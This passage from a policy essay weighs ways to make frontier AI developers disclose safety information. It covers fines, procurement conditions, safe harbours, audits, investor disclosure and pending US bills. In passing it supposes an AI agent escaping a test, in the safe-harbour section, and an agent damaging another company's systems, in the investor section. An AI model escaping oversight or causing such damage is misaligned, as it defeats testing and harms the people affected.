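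Daily fines can close much of this gap. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill introduced in July 2026, originally set a maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). After 90 days the maximum would be $90 million. With a 10% chance of enforcement, the expected cost would be $9 million, enough to make compliance worthwhile. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a separate Senate bill with a minimum fine of $1 million a day. Daily fines work well for missing documents because the company can stop the fines by publishing. They are harder to apply when a company skipped a safety test before a launch, because a court would have to decide how many days the violation lasted.

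Even a maximum fine of €600 million may not be enough to induce disclosure if the information is very sensitive. If naming its data sources would raise a developer's chance of losing a €2 billion copyright case by five percentage points, disclosure would have an expected cost of €100 million. The developer would then save money by complying only if the chance of receiving the maximum fine exceeded about 17%.

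### Documents as a condition of sale

A large buyer can refuse to purchase any model that lacks certain documents. Nobody then has to detect a violation, because the developer must supply the documents before getting paid. If government contracts earn a developer $50 million a year in profit, it will spend $5 million on documentation to keep them.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a blueprint for federal law, apparently OpenAI's, that would make federal purchases depend on an assessment by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. OpenAI sells to the government and can handle the paperwork, so it could benefit if the condition kept out smaller rivals. There is a precedent in cloud computing, where the FedRAMP programme has vetted the security of services for federal agencies since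 2011.

The main difficulty is CAISI's capacity. The institute warns that the condition will have force only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If it falls behind, agencies will have to wait for the best models or ask for exceptions, and frequent exceptions would teach developers that the documents are optional. A buying rule also has little influence on a company that sells mainly to consumers.

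### Legal protection for companies that disclose

A safe harbour rewards disclosure by protecting a company that meets stated conditions. American aviation has a narrow one. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential system can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the violation involved an accident.

A similar rule could help with AI incidents. Suppose an agent escapes from a test, the penalty is $50 million, and there is a 20% chance that officials will find out on their own. A company that stays silent expects to lose $10 million, while one that reports the escape loses $50 million. If prompt reporting reduced the penalty to $5 million, the company would expect to lose less by reporting. The rule would also address part of OpenAI's complaint that California had singled it out after it disclosed so much.

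Other proposals offer protection more broadly. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in favour of private verification, discusses state markets for verifiers that companies could choose to join. Protection from lawsuits would be an obvious reason to join. A June 2026 draft of what became the FRONTIER Act gave the verifiers themselves a liability shield, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

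A broad safe harbour for disclosure could let a company use paperwork to escape responsibility for harm. If a developer published an accurate report on a weak test and its model later injured someone, the victim would bear the loss. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, would give a developer's other duties consequences. A better rule would reduce the penalty for a late or imperfect report, or for a violation that the company itself reports, and still let victims sue.

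### Test methods beside scores

Developers already want to publish their scores, so a rule could require anyone who advertises a score to publish the test conditions next to it. These would include the exact model version, the number of versions tested, the reasoning effort, the number of tries and the measured train-test overlap. A developer could avoid this by not advertising scores, but few would. Because the rule would cover all advertised scores, no developer would lose customers by being the only one to report its overlap.

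Under a similar American rule, a mutual fund that advertises its performance generally has to give its returns over one, five and ten years, so it cannot show only its best period. A fund can still leave performance out of its advertising.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Mike Lawler want much wider disclosure. In March 2026 they introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which covers how developers build, train and deploy their models. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026), says the public generally can't find out how developers have tested their models.

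The best argument against a statutory disclosure format is that benchmarks change faster than laws. A list of settings to disclose, written for multiple-choice tests, would have left out the software scaffolds that now affect agents' scores. Legislators could have an agency update the list every year, but developers would still look for settings that it did not yet cover.

### Audits and who pays for them

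Audits make violations easier to detect and truthful statements easier to believe. In December 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits.

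The July version of the FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring each large developer to undergo an annual audit of whether it had followed its safety framework, and to publish the report with sensitive parts removed. The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a federally licensed private body that could see unredacted records at any time. Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, likes that verifiers would compete to improve their methods and that the government could revoke their licences for poor work.

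Anthropic circulated a rival draft bill in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. But a developer could hire a more lenient evaluator the following year. Hashim points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

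Licensing auditors discourages lenient reports only if lenient auditors face a real risk of losing their licences. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer, and a critical report would create a 50% chance of losing the contract. That report would cost the auditor $2.5 million on average. If a lenient report would create a 5% chance of losing a licence worth $30 million, it would cost only $1.5 million on average, so the auditor would do better by being lenient. The government would have to raise the chance of losing the licence above 8.3% to reverse the incentive. It could also choose the auditor, or pay auditors from a fee on all developers.

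Financial auditing had the same problem. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The July FRONTIER Act has a weaker safeguard, an annual report by Congress's audit office on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry.

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports an objection from NetChoice, a trade group whose members include large technology companies, that audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets at risk. Confidentiality rules can limit that risk. A harder objection to answer is that nobody yet knows how to establish that a frontier model is safe. Supporters of private verifiers see this as a reason to let several organisations develop the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that, because there are only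 about five frontier developers, the government itself might assess them faster and more independently.

Even before that dispute is settled, auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it promised. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for mandatory, independent audits. One signatory, Public Citizen, is suing five of the companies that such audits would cover.

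### Access for outside researchers

Auditors usually work from an agreed checklist, but independent researchers can look for problems that neither the company nor the regulator thought of. In 2024, a group including several of the transparency index's researchers proposed that AI developers promise not to suspend or sue people who test their models in good faith. The EU's Digital Services Act is a stronger precedent because it lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms.

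For AI, a law could guarantee researchers an account that the developer may not close because of unwelcome findings. It could also let outsiders make a limited number of membership queries to test a developer's claims about its training data.

Someone who wants to attack or copy a model could apply for access as a researcher. Copying a model by distillation requires many answers, so limiting the number of requests would help prevent it, but a single successful way around a safeguard could still do harm. Someone therefore has to approve the applicants. The developer may turn away critics, and an agency may take so long that the model is outdated by the time it approves them.

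### Disclosure to investors

Investors can punish a company by selling its shares or demanding a higher return. US securities law already requires listed companies to disclose "material" information, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) apply this duty to AI more explicitly. Companies would report material AI incidents as they occurred and describe in their annual reports how they manage AI risks.

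The model for such disclosure rules is a 2023 SEC rule requiring companies to report material cybersecurity incidents within four business days. Strauss and colleagues say that companies now report these incidents sooner and in a more comparable form, and appear to spend more on preventing them. They partly credit strong enforcement and the guidance the SEC had been issuing since 2011.

Voluntary reporting on AI has been less informative. Strauss and colleagues examined more than 7,800 filings about AI and found that around two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. They also cite an analysis that found 56% of Fortune 500 companies listed AI as a risk in their annual reports, and a study that found such passages superficial at several well-known companies. A company can meet a vague requirement to discuss risk with a paragraph that would apply equally well to any of its competitors.

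The proposal also had a large gap when Strauss and colleagues wrote it, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies. They want Congress to reverse 2012 changes that made it easier for large companies to raise money without reporting publicly. O'Reilly invests in the Long Term Stock Exchange, which has lobbied over how often companies should report, though that interest has little to do with AI incidents.

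Investors and the public can also care about different things. A €50 million loss is only 0.25% of a €20 billion turnover, so a developer's shareholders may not care about it, but it could bankrupt a smaller company whose systems an AI agent damaged. Investors would care more if developers were liable for such losses. Disclosure to investors therefore works best alongside liability, and is better suited to business risks than to train-test overlap or the working conditions of data labellers.

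### A short label, Anthropic's framework and three federal bills

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz would require far less. In *AI Model Facts*, published by the firm, Perault proposes a short fact sheet for each new base model. It would list the model's release date, training data cutoff date and supported languages, where its developer is headquartered, and links to the terms of service. It might also include results on well-established benchmarks. The firm invests in startups, which Perault says broader rules would burden most, and in the company behind Chatbot Arena.

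Such a label would be cheap to produce and easy to compare. But developers already publish nearly all of this information, because disclosing it doesn't hurt them. The label would also give benchmark scores another prominent place while omitting the test conditions readers need to interpret them. Adding the number of versions tested and the train-test overlap would make it much more useful, and both are factual enough to meet Perault's criteria.

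Perault's legal argument deserves more weight. The Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required companies to assess the risks their services posed to children, partly because the assessments called for subjective opinions. It held that the First Amendment limits such demands even when only the government sees the answers. Perault infers that many rules requiring developers to predict safety risks would be unconstitutional. If that is right, a rule requiring companies to report how many times they ran a test is more likely to survive a court challenge than one requiring them to describe how their models might cause a catastrophe.

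In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a transparency framework for only the largest developers, suggesting thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. These companies would have to publish a plan for managing severe risks and a system card for each model, and lying about whether they had followed the plan would be illegal. Anthropic already published both kinds of document, so the rule would have added little work for it while requiring rivals that disclosed less to do the same. SB 53 later turned much the same idea into law.

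Anthropic's 2026 draft bill would add outside evaluators but override state laws such as SB 53. It would also require the Commerce Department to persuade a court before blocking a model. Hashim sees this as Anthropic trying to protect itself after the government forced two of its models off the market that June. Anthropic has since said it will revise the wording on state laws.

Three stronger bills were before Congress or in draft by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden such laws, but Lori Trahan has since revised it. The table uses FRONTIER's July terms where the revised ones are unclear.

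| Proposal | Main disclosure | Who checks | What a company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perault's label | A short public fact sheet | Not specified | Not specified |
| Anthropic's 2025 framework | A safety plan and system cards | Mainly the public and whistleblowers | A penalty for false statements |
| FRONTIER Act | A safety framework, model reports and redacted audits | Auditors and private verifiers | Daily fines, or an order to stop using a model |
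| MONITOR Act | Evidence for a government approval | Private verifiers | No permission to release the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Government evaluators inside the company | Civil penalties, a blocked release, and liability to third parties |

FRONTIER would require large developers to register and the government to publish the register, a modest provision but one of its most useful for transparency. Buyers and journalists could then see which companies owed an audit report and notice if one was missing, as they would a missing restaurant grade. New York's hiring law has no such register.

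MONITOR, a bill Senator Adam Schiff introduced, uses permission to release a model as its incentive. A company racing its rivals may fear a month's delay more than a fine, so it has a strong reason to give the regulator what it asks for. But it has no similar reason to inform the public unless the bill also makes publication a condition of approval.

SAFE AI would rely least on what companies say about themselves. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, describe it as a floor that states could build on. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would give them a reason to find faults as well as report them. However, most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, by which time several generations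 of models may have been released and replaced. The sponsors of all three bills also have political interests, since voters are worried about AI and each sponsor wants credit for a solution.

### Telling only the government

The United States already has a system in which developers inform the government but the public learns very little. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August, officials reviewed a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling".

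Companies have good reason to take part in this voluntary system. In June the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, and worked with the company on security before they returned. Suppose a model brings in a third of a developer's €20 billion turnover. Losing it for 20 days would cost about €365 million in sales, more than half the maximum EU fine, and the loss would be immediate. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The think tank leans left and often criticises the administration, but the events of June support its description.

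Developers may reveal more in confidential disclosures, which rivals and attackers don't see, than they would in a system card. But buyers can't reward a company for information they never see, so a developer that performs well in a secret test gains little over one that barely passes, and both still have the same reason to compete on public benchmarks. When the criteria are also secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies equally, and a smaller developer that was not at the meeting may not know what to prepare for.

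The government could publish the criteria, the name of each model it tested, the length of the test and whether the developer fixed any serious problems. It could keep the dangerous details confidential. Buyers would then learn something about every model, and developers would have a reason to do better than the minimum.

### Leaks, small firms and gamed scores

Each additional auditor or agency with access to confidential records increases the risk that someone will steal them. Developers can reduce this risk by letting auditors inspect the most sensitive material on the company's own computers. Redaction also protects secrets, but companies can use it to hide embarrassing results. FRONTIER sensibly addresses this by giving the public a redacted report and a verifier the original.

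Perault is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small firms. A $500,000 compliance bill is trivial for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but it is a tenth of revenue for a startup that earns $5 million. Different rules in different states add to the bill. Most of the safety proposals avoid this problem by exempting smaller companies from their main duties. Under the July version of FRONTIER, for example, a developer counted as large only if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million. The objection has more force against California's training-data law, which applies to companies of any size, and against rules that require the kind of openness that might create an openness trap.

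Heavy penalties for mistakes can lead to vague disclosures, because lawyers prefer statements that can't be wrong. Rules can counter this by requiring numbers, dates and names, and by treating honest estimates leniently if the company explains its method. An estimate that 4% to 7% of test questions appeared in the training data is imperfect, but it is far more useful to a buyer than a promise to "take contamination seriously".

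Ratings bring a different problem, because developers can choose which points to earn. Suppose a government agreed to buy only from developers that scored at least 60 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Anthropic, which scored 46 in 2025, would need 14 more points and could pursue the easiest of the 54 it missed. It might pass without revealing anything about its training data or its train-test overlap. Companies would also lobby the researchers over the wording of each indicator, since a single point could decide a contract. The government would do better to name the few disclosures it needs and refuse any model that lacks one of them, whatever its total score.
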